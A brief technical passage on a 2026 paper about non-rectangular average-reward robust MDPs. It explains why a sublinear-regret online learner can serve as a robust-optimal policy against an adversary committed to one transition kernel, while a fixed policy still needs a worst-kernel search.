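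*Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) reports a projected policy-gradient method for general linked sets, with an analysis of the search for the worst kernel, under the assumption that the chains are ergodic. Its own result avoids that search when the aim is to find a good policy. If the adversary must commit to one kernel, any online learning algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than time can be turned into a robust-optimal policy. Such an algorithm learns to do nearly as well as the best policy for whichever kernel the adversary chose, and the reward lost during learning becomes negligible in the long-run average. A fixed policy cannot adapt in this way, so evaluating it still requires finding the kernel under which it does worst.
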